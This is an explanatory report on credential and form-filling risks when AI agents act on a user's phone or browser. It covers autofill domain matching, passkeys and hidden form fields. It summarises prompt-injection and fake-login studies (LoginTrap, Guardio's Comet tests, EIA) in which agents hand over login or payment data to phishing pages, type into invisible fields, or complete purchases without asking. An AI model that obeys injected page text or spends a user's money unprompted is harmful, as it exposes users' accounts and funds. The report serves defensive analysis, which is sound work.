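# Credential and form-filling risks when AI agents act on a user's phone

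## How forms get filled on a phone, with and without an AI agent

An AI agent on a phone is a program that reads the screen, then taps, types and moves between apps to carry out a request its user made in ordinary words. Many of these requests involve filling in a form. A shop needs a delivery address, for example, and an airline needs a passport number. Most services first require a credential, which is anything that proves who the customer is, such as a password, a one-time code from a text message, or a passkey (a cryptographic credential that works only with the service it was created for and can't be typed into another).

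Phones had form-filling software long before they had AI agents. Autofill enters saved names, addresses, cards or passwords into a form. A password manager stores credentials and offers them to the sites and apps they belong to. Researchers have published attacks on both for years, so the ways automated form-filling goes wrong are well documented. How much of this research applies to agents depends on how closely they resemble the older tools in how they fill forms, and in some respects the two are quite different.

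Suppose a shopper wants to repeat a grocery order, but the shop's app has signed her out. To place the order, someone has to enter her password, then a one-time code the shop texts her, then her new delivery address and a card number.

### The form without an agent

Google's *Autofill framework* describes three parties involved in filling in an app's form on Android. The app shows the fields, an autofill service (usually a password manager) holds the saved data, and Android runs the workflow between them. Android has worked this way since version 8.0. An installed app can act as the autofill service only if the user chooses it in the settings.

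Google's *Build autofill services*, a guide for developers, describes how a password manager fills a form on Android. When the shopper touches the email field, Android sends the password manager a structured description of the screen, including the fields, their labels, and the identity of the app or, for a web page, the site's domain. The password manager looks for a saved entry that belongs to that app or site, a check known as domain matching. If it has nothing suitable, it returns an empty answer and the shopper sees no suggestion. Otherwise, it returns one or more sets of values, with each value tied to a particular field, and Android shows the sets as a short list. A household with two accounts at the same shop would see two options. The shopper picks one, and the values go into the fields.

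The password manager can require the user to unlock it with a fingerprint or a primary password before that last step. Until the user does, it can show a label in place of the data. For a card, Google suggests showing the bank's name and the last four digits, and withholding the full number until the user enters the card's verification code. Android lets developers build these protections into their services but does not require them.

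The password manager also has to work out what each field is for. The grocery app's developers can attach hints that mark one field as a username and another as a password. If they haven't, the password manager guesses from the text in and around the field. In both cases it relies on information from whoever wrote the form, and a dishonest author may have reason to mislabel a field.

The address and the card go through much the same steps as the password. The software can refuse to offer a password anywhere but the service it belongs to, but the shopper may want to give her address or card to any shop. Domain matching therefore does little to protect these details, and they are mostly protected by the shopper looking at the form and deciding whether to fill it in. The software usually doesn't store the one-time code, which arrives as a message. She copies it into the form or accepts the keyboard's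 offer to do so.

The software acts only when she touches a field, and all it does is fill fields. She presses "Sign in" and, later, "Place order" herself.

### The agent's loop

An agent starts from the user's request, and nobody needs to touch a field. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a study of what phone agents' screenshots reveal, describes the agent's work as a loop of perception, decision and action. The agent captures the screen and passes the image to an AI model, together with the user's request and, usually, some record of the steps so far. The model returns an action, such as a tap at a certain point or text to type. The agent carries out the action, captures the new screen and repeats the process until the model's output indicates that the task is finished.

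For the grocery order, the first turns are harmless. The agent opens the app, finds the order history and taps the button to reorder. Then the sign-in page appears, and the loop processes it like any other picture of the screen. The loop itself doesn't compare the app's identity with a saved entry, as a password manager does, or distinguish a password from other text the agent might type, such as "semi-skimmed milk". Such checks are present only if the designer adds them, and the makers of commercial agents do add some. Autofill, by contrast, starts by matching the data to the app or site requesting it.

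Some agents read Android's accessibility tree as well as a screenshot. The tree is a structured list of the elements on the screen and their properties, and it exists so that screen readers can describe an app to blind users. Of the ten phone-agent systems that Cen and colleagues list, four take both the tree and the screenshot, and six take only the screenshot. The choice matters for forms because a screenshot shows roughly what the user would see, while the tree can include elements that the user would not see.

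The models that do this well are often too large to run on a phone, so the phone sends the screenshots to a provider's servers. Cen and colleagues measured how much personal information the provider, or anyone else with access to the stored screenshots, could extract from them. They planted 2,960 pieces of personal information in screenshots from agent runs across 16 apps and asked vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) to find it. The models had a success rate of up to 82.5%. The study used synthetic people and assumed a passive observer who did not tamper with the screen. It measured how much an ordinary run exposes but did not measure how often anyone abuses it. If the shopper's saved card details or the texted code appear on the screen during the run, they go to the server whether or not the task needed them, unless the agent's maker masks them first.

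Prompt injection is the agent loop's best-known weakness, and autofill has no real counterpart to it. The term covers text or images in a page, message or app that an agent treats as instructions. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen together, and has no fully reliable way to tell the user's instructions from other text on the page. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the help page for its phone agent, says the injected content may be invisible to the user but visible to the agent. Its examples of possible results are an order the user never confirmed, a changed delivery address, and messages sent through an app's chat function.

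Strangers can put text on the screen of a grocery app. Sellers write product descriptions, customers write reviews, and couriers send messages. In principle, any of this text can give an AI agent a new task at any step of its loop, including the step just before it fills in the address. A password manager may misidentify a field on the same screen, but it doesn't follow instructions written in a review.

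An agent can make mistakes even without an attacker. Google also warns that Gemini may tap the wrong button, put the wrong quantity in a cart or complete a purchase without permission.

### Where the agent runs

What an agent can reach on a phone depends on how it accesses the screen. The most orderly route is through the phone's operating system. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a framework open only to assistants that the phone's manufacturer has preinstalled and that hold a special permission. The assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, which it uses one after another, and Android allows only one such session at a time. The first time the assistant wants to use an app, Android shows the user a permission dialog. The apps run on a virtual display, a separate screen where the assistant can work while the user does something else. The assistant captures that screen,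 sends taps, swipes and text to it, and can hand control back to the user.

The grocery shop's developers do not have to change anything for this to work. That is convenient, but it also means that the agent uses pages designed for people, with no separate interface where the shop could set terms for agents.

An agent from anyone else has to use another channel, such as Android's accessibility services, which let an app read what other apps show and perform taps on the user's behalf. Another option is the Android Debug Bridge (adb), which developers use to control a phone from a computer. Midscene.js' *API reference (Android)* shows an agent controlling a phone over adb, which can also run through a remote server. Neither channel was designed for AI agents, and both can give broad powers over the device.

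Open research agents of this sort matter here mainly because researchers can inspect how they work, so much of the published testing uses them. They are also capable enough to make the results useful. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks, the ten systems in Cen and colleagues' list had reported success rates between 65.9% and 84.5%, and several used 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken. But a finding about an agent that uses the debugging channel does not necessarily apply to one inside Google's framework, where the system asks for permission and restricts the set of apps.

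This division may not last. The Next Web's *Gemini Live gains agentic tasks, voice inbox control and personal intelligence* (2026) reports that a settlement under the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to let rival assistants access comparable functions on Android by July 2027.

A browser agent reads web pages, follows links and fills in forms, and it may use the logins and other data saved in the browser. The shopper would use this kind of agent to order through the shop's website. Most of the older work on autofill attacks also concerns web pages, so browser agents are the easiest to compare with it. A native app has no address bar for the user to check, which can hurt, but Android can identify which installed app is in front, which can help.

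An agent can sometimes complete a task without using the screen. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, distinguishes Google's screen control from its connectors, which let Gemini work with a service in the background. Connectors cover Gmail, Google Sheets and a few outside services, such as Spotify and Canva. According to Google, Gemini uses a connected app where it can and the screen otherwise. With a connector, there is no login page to fill in during the task, but the agent still has some standing access to the account.

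### What people can use in late 2026

Google's task automation for Android apps, which its help pages call screen automation, is the closest thing in general use to the agent in the grocery example. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, recounts that it began in March 2026 with six apps (Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks), first on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and then on Google's Pixel 10. The newer Pixel 11 has had it since launch. In July Google put the number of apps at more than 40. By 12 November the allowlist, the list of apps the agent is allowed to use, held 114 on the stable version of Android 17, with 20 more on a test version. Siddiqui found that Gemini could not yet directly operate two of the listed apps, Microsoft Word and Outlook. The feature was at first available in the United States and Korea, and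 in the week of 12 November Google announced its extension to the UK, India and Japan.

Two journalists tried ordering through Gemini. Siddiqui asked for a meal from Zomato, an Indian delivery app. Gemini ended up in a settings screen but got out of it, found the restaurant and the dish, chose the right portion and filled the cart, then left the payment to Siddiqui. Singh had it add groceries in Blinkit, another Indian app, which worked after some back-and-forth. Singh had to grant permission for each app separately and also made the payment. These are single users' reports of ordinary orders with nobody interfering, so they are some evidence of Gemini's competence but little evidence about its security.

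Gemini Spark is a broader agent that runs longer jobs across Google's services and the web. It appeared in May 2026, and Google renamed it Tasks in October. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) reports that it became free in the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India on 17 November. The same update let it call businesses, make appointments and buy things. The user can set a budget, and Google requires a person's approval before the agent gives out payment details or private account information.

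According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a help page that predates the name change, Spark can control the user's own Chrome browser only on a computer. In that browser, it can use every site where the user is already signed in and, with permission, logins from Google's Password Manager. In other cases, it can use a remote browser on Google's machines. If a site in the remote browser requires a login, the task pauses until the user takes over and signs in.

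Chrome's own agent, auto browse, has been available on Android since 18 August 2026 to subscribers to Google's paid AI Pro and AI Ultra plans in the United States (Dsilva, 2026, *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*). The desktop-only limit applies to Spark's use of the local browser, not to auto browse. Android Central's *Gemini's auto-browse in Chrome is finally here for Android* (2026) describes Google's demonstration, a purchase from a pet shop. The agent showed a plan, and once the user started the task, it went through the site and added the item to the cart. The product needed customizing, so the agent waited for the user to fill in that part.

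In May, Brooks (2026) announced in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* that Gemini would help fill in forms across Android apps, including Chrome, for users who opted in. Chrome's version reached the general public in the United States on 28 October, on desktop, Android and iOS. It draws on Gmail to fill in more than names, addresses and card numbers, according to *Google Chrome rolling out ‘Suggested by Gemini’ autofill* (Li, 2026). *Chrome can now pull autofill suggestions straight from Gmail* (Oberoi, 2026) lists order numbers, parcel tracking numbers and flight bookings as the kinds of information the feature offers. An earlier test version could also draw on Google Photos and other connected apps, but the released one appears to use only Gmail.

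This is still autofill, because the user touches a field, sees a suggestion labeled as coming from Gemini, and decides whether to accept it. Nothing navigates or presses buttons for her. But while a conventional autofill store contains what she typed or agreed to save, these values can come from her inbox, which contains whatever other people have sent her and much more than she is likely to remember. It is therefore more important than before that she check the suggestion. Chrome can show where a suggestion came from, which should help if people look.

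### The decisions inside one grocery order

The shopper now hands her whole grocery order to an agent. Someone or something still has to decide who receives her data, which fields get filled, what each tap does, who handles her credentials, what the signed-in account allows, and who approves the result. With ordinary autofill, she decides most of these herself, often without noticing. When she delegates the order, these decisions are split among her, the agent, the phone and the shop.

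Only the grocery shop should receive the sign-in details. But the sign-in page could belong to the shop's own app, to a web page shown in an embedded browser inside the app, or to an imitation of either. A password manager checks the app or site asking for the details against its saved entry. An agent that just types what it has been told judges the page by its appearance, unless its maker has built in a better check. The company that runs the model may also receive the details, as the screenshot experiments show.

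Even on the right page, a user or an agent has to decide how much information to enter. A shop needs an address and perhaps a phone number. If the form also has a box for date of birth, a user might leave it blank out of mild irritation. An agent whose goal is to get past the page may well fill it in if it has the answer. Google warns that Spark can give websites a user's name, contact information, files and preferences during a task.

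The agent chooses where to tap from a screenshot that is already a moment old. The button is normally still there, but if something has since appeared over it, or if the button does something other than its label suggests, the tap triggers an unintended action. The shopper runs the same risk when she taps for herself, but she is watching the live screen.

The password can be entered in broadly three ways. The agent can type it, in which case the model or the software around it has to hold the password. A password manager can enter it without passing it through the model, which is a brokered fill. Or the shopper can type it herself and then hand control back to the agent, which is a takeover. Google's phone agent relies on takeover for passwords and card details, and Google tells users not to enter them in the chat. The shop texts a one-time code to prove that the person signing in has the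 phone, but the agent is also on the phone. If the agent can read her messages as well as type her password, both the password and the code pass through one program.

After login, the account stays open. This signed-in state, called the session, probably matters more in practice than the login, because agents often don't need to log in. Google notes that an assistant works with the data and context an app already has on the phone, so an agent will often find the account open and never handle the password. It can then use whatever the app offers, which in a grocery app may include stored cards, old addresses and a chat window. Someone who wants a shopper's groceries delivered elsewhere doesn't need to steal her password if they can get the agent to change the address.

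Approval is the last step, and current products leave it to the user more firmly than any other decision. Gemini fills the cart and leaves the user to pay. Google also holds her responsible for what the agent does during the task, including unexpected purchases. But by the time she sees the checkout page, the agent may have gone through perhaps twenty screens without her. She will probably notice an absurd total, but whether she notices that the delivery is going to her old flat depends on how prominently the shop shows the address and how carefully people check a task they delegated to save effort.

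## Checking which site or app receives the password

When the grocery shop asks the shopper to sign in again, there has to be a check that the page asking for her password belongs to the shop. Domain matching does this well on the web but is less reliable in Android apps.

### How domain matching works

When the shopper first logs in to the shop's website, her password manager saves the password with the site's domain, the part of the web address that identifies its owner, such as shop.example. After that, it offers the password only where the browser reports a matching domain, so it doesn't offer it on a lookalike page with a different domain.

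This works because a domain is hard to fake. Only one party controls shop.example at a time, and when a browser connects over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection, it also checks a certificate showing that the server has a right to the name. Anyone can copy a site's logo, layout and wording, so they are not reliable evidence of who runs it.

People are not very good at this comparison. Aonzo, Merlo and colleagues (2018), in *Phishing Attacks on Modern Android*, give the example of an address that uses unusual characters to look like facebook.com. A person may well read it as facebook.com, but the software treats it as a different name and doesn't suggest a password. The missing suggestion is a warning, but the user can ignore it and paste the password in by hand.

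*The Emperor's New Autofill Framework* (Oesch, Gautam and Ruoti, 2021) lists three conditions for safe autofill. The user has to authorize the fill, the password has to belong to the site or app that receives it, and nobody else should be able to access the password afterward. Domain matching only addresses the second condition.

### Where the comparison is too loose

A company usually uses more than one web address. A shop might have its login page at accounts.shop.example and its help pages at help.shop.example. A password manager that required an identical address would often fail to offer a password the user needs, so Android instructs managers to reduce an address to its parent domain before matching. The e Foundation, which makes a variant of Android, publishes a copy of these instructions in its source code. The instructions rely on the Public Suffix List, a public record of endings,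 such as .co.uk, under which unrelated people can register names. Without the list, a careless rule could treat every site ending in .co.uk as the same site.

The drawback is that the manager treats everything under the parent domain alike. If the shop lets customers publish pages there, or an attacker breaks into a neglected part of the site, the manager may offer the main password on those pages too, and a malicious page may trick the user into tapping to release it. Oesch and colleagues suggest that sites could publish a list of the exact pages that should receive passwords, but they leave the design to future research.

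The researchers also found that password managers on phones skipped checks that some desktop managers made. They tested 14 password managers, 12 of them on Android, using an iPhone with iOS 13 and an emulated Pixel 2 with Android 9. In mobile browsers, every manager matched passwords to the right domain, but none checked that the connection was secure or where the form would send the password. On an insecure connection, someone on the same public Wi-Fi network may be able to serve a fake page under the real site's domain, which would pass the domain check. The researchers mostly blame Apple and Google, whose autofill systems didn't give managers the information to make these checks.

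A web page can also display another site's login form in a frame. Apple's Password AutoFill filled such forms and password managers could not prevent it, while Android left the choice to each manager. Banning the practice outright would break some legitimate apps. The e Foundation's copy of Android's documentation gives the example of a finance app that lets customers log in to several banks.

### Which website an Android app belongs to

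A native app has no web address, so a password manager needs another way to tell which saved password goes with it. Android identifies an app by its package name, which the developer chooses and which often looks like a web address written backward. Facebook's is com.facebook.katana. Aonzo and colleagues think this resemblance misled even the developers of leading password managers. The owner of facebook.com controls every web address that ends in that name, but nobody controls the package names that begin with com.facebook. The only guarantee is that each package name is unique on Google's Play Store and on any one phone.

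The researchers examined Keeper, Dashlane, LastPass, 1Password and Google Smart Lock. Keeper, Dashlane and LastPass guessed an app's website from details its developer supplies, such as the package name or the website in the store listing. Using test apps, the researchers got each of these three to offer a password saved for another company's site, even when that site had no app of its own. 1Password left the choice entirely to the user, who could search all her saved logins. Only Google Smart Lock matched apps to sites securely.

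A wrong match is, in at least one respect, worse than having no password manager. On the web, a phishing page gets no suggestion, which may alert the user. In these tests, the false app got one, and a user who relies on her password manager would reasonably take that as a sign that the app was genuine.

Both research groups favor having a site publish a list of the apps that belong to it. The shop puts a file on its website, in a format called Digital Asset Links, that identifies each app by its package name and a fingerprint of the key that signed it. Every Android developer signs apps with a private key, so an impostor can copy the name but not the signature. The password manager reads the file from the shop's domain, compares the fingerprint with that of the installed app, and offers the password only if they match, which restores the exact comparison that protects people on the web.

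Oesch and colleagues want the app to declare its websites, in addition to each website declaring the app, so that an attacker who takes over an app can reach fewer passwords. Apple's Password AutoFill required both declarations, and in their tests it rejected lookalike apps that had the right details but the wrong signature. Android left these checks to password managers. None of the 12 they tested required both declarations, and only two verified the app's signature.

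Embedded browsers complicate this further, because the app and the web page inside it may belong to different parties. The safe rule is to match the password to the page. Most Android password managers in the 2021 tests matched it to the app or refused to fill at all. Matching it to the app meant that a malicious page inside a legitimate app could receive the app's password.

The opposite case, in which a dishonest app displays a genuine login page, is harder to fix. The password manager correctly matches the page and fills in the password, but Android and iOS both let an app run its own code in a page it embeds, so the app can read the password. Oesch and colleagues assumed, without testing this on people, that users would accept the manager's offer in these situations, though earlier phishing research makes it a fair assumption. They recommend that the phone put a stand-in password in the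 page and substitute the real one only as the form goes to the right server.

### What Android and the vendors have changed

Password manager developers were already deploying fixes when Aonzo and colleagues published in 2018. Google's autofill was stricter from early on. According to the Android Developers Blog (2017), developers had to declare the link between an app and a website in both places, then send Google a form, before the two could share logins. Aonzo and colleagues considered this secure but doubted that a manual form could work for millions of apps.

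According to the current Android Developers guide, a website and its app can share logins through Credential Manager, Android's newer sign-in system, only if a link between them is declared. The website must have a file that lists the app, its signing fingerprint and the permission to share logins. For passwords, the app must also point back to that file.

Under Android's instructions to developers, a password manager shouldn't trust the web domain an app reports unless it has verified that domain, according to the e Foundation's copy of the source code. If the manager can't verify the link between the app and the domain, but its developer still considers it appropriate to fill the password, the manager should warn the user. A manager that followed these instructions would avoid most of the failures described above, but the 2021 tests showed that developers did this verification unevenly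 when Android left it to them. Those tests used software that is now several years old, so they don't show how any particular manager behaves today.

The check also depends on website owners publishing the file. In 2018, Aonzo and colleagues looked up 8,821 domains taken from password managers, all with a login page. About 8% had a link file of some kind, and only 2% named an Android app in the way Google's documentation required. specification.website's */.well-known/assetlinks.json* puts adoption at 5.6% in a September 2026 sample of 668,523 websites. The newer sample covers the web at large, including sites that have no app and no need for the file, so the lower figure doesn't show that adoption has fallen.

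Counting apps is probably more informative. Oesch and colleagues found that link files covered 10% of 4,081 popular paid apps and 20% of 9,345 popular free ones. For the rest, a password manager had to refuse to fill in the password, ask the user or guess, and guessing caused the 2018 failures.

### When the agent has the password as text

All of these checks need software that records where each password belongs. If the shopper writes her password in her request, or the agent keeps it in its notes, it is only text, with nothing connecting it to shop.example. The agent then has to judge the page by its appearance, as people do without a password manager, and phishing pages exist because people often get this wrong.

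An agent could be better than most people at checking where a password is going, because it doesn't get tired and can read the whole address every time. But many agents work mainly from screenshots, which may not show the whole address, and native apps have no address to read. In a phishing attack, the attacker also wrote the page that the agent is judging.

The browser's other protections also lose some of their value. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that browsers require a user's action before some sensitive operations and show the site's address at the top of the screen. Both measures depend on a person acting and looking. With an agent, software does the tapping, and the user may never see the page. The user's approval of each fill, which every mobile autofill system required in the 2021 tests, probably loses some value too. Approval is useful largely because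 a person would notice a password request at an odd moment.

Iqbal concludes that security can't depend on the model's judgment and that the checks have to run in ordinary code, which text on a page can't influence. Iqbal built a system called INTACT that identifies which party wrote each element of a page and limits what the agent can do with that element. On 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got through INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. Those that got through INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT assumes that the site itself is trustworthy, so it guards against a malicious advertisement on a real shop's page but not against a fake shop. Domain matching would still be needed to keep the password from the fake shop.

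### How often agents fall for a false login

In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent doing an ordinary task can be led to a fake login page and made to give up private data there. They cloned 80 real web pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites and paired them with 1,175 tasks, such as finding or comparing something on the page. Each clone had a pop-up that presented login as necessary to continue. The attacker in this study controls the pages but doesn't know the user's task or which agent and model will visit.

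The researchers ran the open-source agent Browser-Use with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agent went to the false login in 93% of runs and entered private data there in 86%, so it disclosed data in about 92% of the runs that reached the false login.

Once the agent had accepted that it needed to log in, it seldom failed to do so, which suggests that it is a poor idea to rely on the model to reconsider at the login page. The failures were half-completed forms, runs that ended early and returns to the original task. They aren't clear signs of caution, since a limit of five steps per run may account for some of them.

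Guo and colleagues recommend a safeguard that acts earlier, when the agent is about to leave its task for a login the user never mentioned. This would prevent all the later problems, but it depends on judging whether the task really needs a login, and the models judged this badly in 93% of runs. Checking the domain when the password is filled in doesn't require that judgment. If a password manager had held the password, it would have found no entry for the false site and offered nothing, whatever the model had concluded. Ideally, an agent would have both safeguards, but if a designer can build only one, the domain check looks like the better choice for passwords.

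Domain matching would protect only passwords, but the study counted an attack as successful when the agent entered the private information it had been given. As with ordinary autofill, domain matching does little to protect names, addresses and phone numbers.

The averages also understate what an attacker could do with many visitors. The researchers gave each of the 80 pages nine attempts, repeating three tasks three times, and every page obtained private data from each of the four models at least once. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 usually disclosed it on the first attempt. They also completed the false login most consistently once they reached it, and Guo and colleagues suggest that their strength at completing tasks made them more vulnerable. Four models are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that more capable agents will be safer here.

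The researchers then kept GPT-4o as the model and compared three agent designs. In Browser-Use, the model chooses each browser action directly. LiteWebAgent first describes an action and then works out which page element to use. Skyvern has separate components for planning, acting and validating. The agents entered the false login in 84% to 94% of runs and disclosed data in 68% to 89%, averaging 79%.

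LiteWebAgent disclosed less, perhaps because its extra stage gave it more chances to make mistakes filling in the form. Skyvern's validation doesn't appear to have helped much. It checks that the work is progressing, and it may have counted completing the false login as progress once that login was part of the plan.

Guo and colleagues also tried defenses in the task instructions, the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions from its maker) and a layer that supervises its actions. These reduced disclosure but did not eliminate it, which isn't surprising because added instructions still depend on the model to recognize a false login.

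These rates probably don't describe the phone agents people can buy. The researchers supplied synthetic private data as text alongside the task, whereas Google's phone agent hands password entry to the user. The agents ran in desktop browsers, and newer models were already available when the study came out. The test began with the agent already on the attacker's page, so it doesn't show how often an agent would end up there. The pages also ran on a local test system, so the study is weak evidence of how agents would treat a lookalike web address. It is best read as a test of what happens when an agent has private data in text and only the agent's own judgment protects that data. An open-source phone agent with a password in its instructions would be in much the same position.

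### Tests of the Comet browser

Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, has tested Perplexity's commercial browser, Comet. The Hacker News (2025) covered the tests that August and reported that browsers like Comet could interact with phishing pages and fake shops without the user's knowledge.

Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes a test in which researchers set up a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet added the watch to the cart, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio does not report how many runs ended each way.

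iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* describes a more reassuring test by a journalist, in which Comet filled a cart but would not check out with personal and payment details. This report and Guardio's may well both be accurate, since Guardio's own runs varied so much. Guardio has a commercial interest in alarming findings, but it did report the refusals.

Domain matching would not have prevented the false purchase, because it doesn't apply to cards. Only judging the shop better or pausing before payment could have stopped it.

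For the phishing test, the researchers posed as a Wells Fargo manager and sent an email from a new ProtonMail account. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Google Safe Browsing, which warns of known dangerous sites, had not flagged it. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank and opened the link. It then asked the user to enter her login details and helped fill in the form.

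Here the agent brought the user to the false page and left at least part of the login to her, which is close to what a phone agent does in a takeover. A takeover can keep the password from the model, but it doesn't help the user identify whose page she is on. She arrives mid-task without having seen the email or the link, and the page probably looks more trustworthy because her assistant opened it.

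After taking over from the agent, a user is safer if she lets her password manager fill in the form and stops if it doesn't offer a saved password. The risk is also smaller with Google's phone agent, which has fewer chances to open a lookalike app because it works only in apps on an allowlist. The allowlist doesn't identify pages embedded in those apps, though, and an agent that browses the open web has many more chances to go wrong.

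Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* reports a later test in which Comet refused the early versions of a phishing page but accepted the fourth and handed over login details. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist the next version of the same scam. A domain check would have rejected every version, because none was at an address for which the user had a saved password.

### What passkeys prevent and what they leave open

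With a passkey, the login no longer depends on anyone recognizing the right page. When the shopper creates a passkey for the grocery shop, her phone or password manager makes a pair of cryptographic keys. The shop receives the public key, and the private key stays with her. To log her in, the shop sends a new random value, and her phone signs it with the private key, usually after she uses her fingerprint or enters a PIN. The shop then checks the signature with the public key.

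The browser or the phone's operating system ties each passkey login to the domain of the site that requested it. A lookalike site has a different domain, so the phone finds no matching passkey. An attacker who copied an old signature couldn't reuse it, because each login requires a signature on a new random value. An injected instruction also can't make an agent reveal a password, because a passkey login doesn't use one.

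Android Developers describes passkeys as phishing-resistant. To share them with its Android app, a website must publish the same link file it would for passwords, including the app's signing fingerprint. The protection in apps therefore still depends on the website owner listing the right apps.

Many services that accept passkeys also accept a password, often with a texted code, in case the user loses her phone. A fake page can ask for the password and code instead of the passkey. An agent that has the password and can read the user's texts could supply both, so a passkey protects the user much less while the agent can still log in the older way.

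A passkey also proves the user's identity to the site without proving that the site is honest. A fake shop could let her create a new passkey for its domain, or take an order with no login at all. Guardio's fake Walmart shop needed only an address and a card, so a passkey would have made no difference.

The user can also approve a genuine login for a task she didn't request. If an injected instruction has changed the agent's task, the agent may open the real shop and bring up the real passkey request. The domain is correct, and she may give her fingerprint out of habit because she was expecting some kind of login. The passkey does not limit what the agent then does in her account.

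## Form fields the user cannot see

The shopper protects her name, address and phone number mostly by looking at the form before filling it in. But a form can contain fields she can't see.

### How a form can ask for more than it shows

A web page reaches the browser as code that lists every field in a form and how to draw it. The page's author can make a field transparent, place it beyond the edge of the screen or cover it with something else. A user might then see two boxes in a form that has eight. Autofill works from the code, so when the user touches one box and accepts a suggestion, it generally fills every field it has a value for.

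In *Fill in the Blanks*, a study of browser autofill, Lin, Ilia and Polakis (2020) point out that a website can read values as soon as they are in the form, before the user submits it. Abandoning the page at that point may not protect the data.

The Hacker News (2017) credits Ricardo Martin Rodriguez, a security analyst at ElevenPaths, with finding the problem in 2013. In January 2017, Viljami Kuosmanen, a Finnish web developer, published a demonstration that drew press attention to it. His page showed fields for a name and an email address and hid six more, for phone number, organization, street address, postal code, city and country.

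Tracking companies were already using a version of this on real sites. *No boundaries for user identities*, a report from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), describes scripts that collected email addresses from the logins saved in people's browsers. The scripts were on 1,110 of the million most popular websites. All the major browsers filled in a saved username immediately, whether or not the login form was visible. According to *No boundaries*, a later Princeton summary, these findings led to many fixes, but the root causes remain because they are part of the web's design.

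### What the 2020 study found

Lin and colleagues tested Firefox, Chrome, Brave, Edge, Safari and Opera against seven ways of hiding a field. Firefox filled the field with all seven methods. The other browsers left it empty with the two simplest methods and filled it with the other five methods.

In late 2019 the researchers crawled the 100,000 most popular websites, following links one step from each home page. They counted a hidden field only if the browser filled it. Firefox filled forms on 21,589 sites and gave data to hidden fields on 5,295 (24.5%). Chrome filled forms on more sites, 31,621, but gave data to hidden fields on only 1,843 (5.8%), because it had some visibility checks and Firefox had none. The true numbers were probably higher, since the crawler couldn't reach forms that appear only after a login.

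These counts don't measure how many sites meant to take the data. Some sites hide a field to catch bots, expecting real visitors to leave it empty. On 272 of the Chrome sites, every hidden field duplicated a visible one, which fits that explanation. But autofill can fill in these fields too, which has stopped some real customers from registering.

Other cases are harder to excuse. A Brazilian retailer asked visitors for a postal code to show them delivery times, but hidden fields in the form also collected their full name, email address and phone number. On 27 sites, code from a marketing company showed a form with a visible field for an email address and hidden fields for first and last names. The form sent all three directly to the company.

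### How browsers and password managers responded

Firefox relied on a notice that named the categories of data it was about to enter, but the categories were too broad to help much. A visitor might see a field for her country and a notice about her address, while a hidden field collected her street name. Lin, Ilia and Polakis counted 650 sites where the notice was too vague to reveal what the hidden fields collected. In their report to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, they asked it to leave hidden fields empty and to describe the data more precisely.

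When the study came out, the developers of Chromium, the code behind Chrome, Edge, Opera and Brave, were working on a fix. Four years later, Fu and Wang found no significant improvement in the browsers' checks (*Leaky Autofill*, 2024). They tested the same six browsers and 24 separate password managers, using 15 ways of hiding a field and three types of form. The software filled the hidden field in 58.7% of 1,032 tests, and every product failed at least once. Managers built into browsers filled it in about 81% of their tests, compared with about 51% for separate password managers.

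Login forms had the highest rate of the three types, 65.7%. Domain matching limits the damage, because a hidden password field can obtain only the password for the site it is on. That password can still be stolen if someone else's code is running on the genuine page, such as a malicious browser extension or a third-party script.

LastPass confirmed the findings but had not fixed the problem when Fu and Wang published. 1Password and Bitwarden replied that thorough visibility checks could hurt performance and make their products less pleasant to use. The performance argument looks weak because Lin and colleagues' Chrome extension checked a page for hidden fields in 13 milliseconds on average, although it covered fewer hiding methods than Fu and Wang later tried.

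Both studies used desktop browsers. Password managers on Android also work from a structured description of the screen, so they too could read something different from what the user sees. The studies don't show how often this happens on phones.

### What different agents can see

An agent's exposure to hidden fields depends on how it reads the page. According to Guo and colleagues, many web agents combine a screenshot with some version of the page's code, because the code is long and cluttered and much of a page's meaning is in its layout. The software around the model may first filter the code or reduce it to a numbered list of things to click.

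An agent that reads a page's code can find a hidden field and have no reason to treat it differently from the others. A filter removes the field only if it checks whether fields are visible, and browser makers have struggled with that check for years.

An agent that works only from screenshots, as many phone agents do, cannot see hidden fields and so does not try to fill them. But if it taps a visible field and accepts an autofill suggestion, the hidden fields may be filled too, because autofill works from the form's code.

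Agents that combine code and screenshots can fail in a less obvious way. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested one such agent, SeeAct, which works in two stages. The model first looks at a screenshot and describes the next action, such as typing the recipient's name. It then uses the screenshot and the page's code to choose the field to type in.

The researchers started with a collection of tasks on real websites and selected 177 steps that involved personal data. They added an invisible field to saved copies of the pages, along with text presenting the field as the right place for the data. The attacker in this scenario controls some of the site's code, perhaps through a compromised software library, but doesn't know what the user has asked the agent to do.

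Across 24 combinations of field design and position, the agent typed the personal detail into the invisible field in 4% to 70% of steps when it used GPT-4V, the strongest of the three models tested. The other two models peaked lower, at 49% and 16%, partly because they often failed at the step even on a clean page.

The screenshot did prevent a larger leak. The researchers also tried to get the agent to reveal the user's entire request, which for a flight booking might include her travel dates, destination and email address. This never worked while the field was invisible, because the first stage worked from a screenshot of a normal-looking page and selected one ordinary detail to type. The second stage could only put that detail in the wrong field. When the researchers made the added text faintly visible, GPT-4V typed the whole request in up to 16% of steps.

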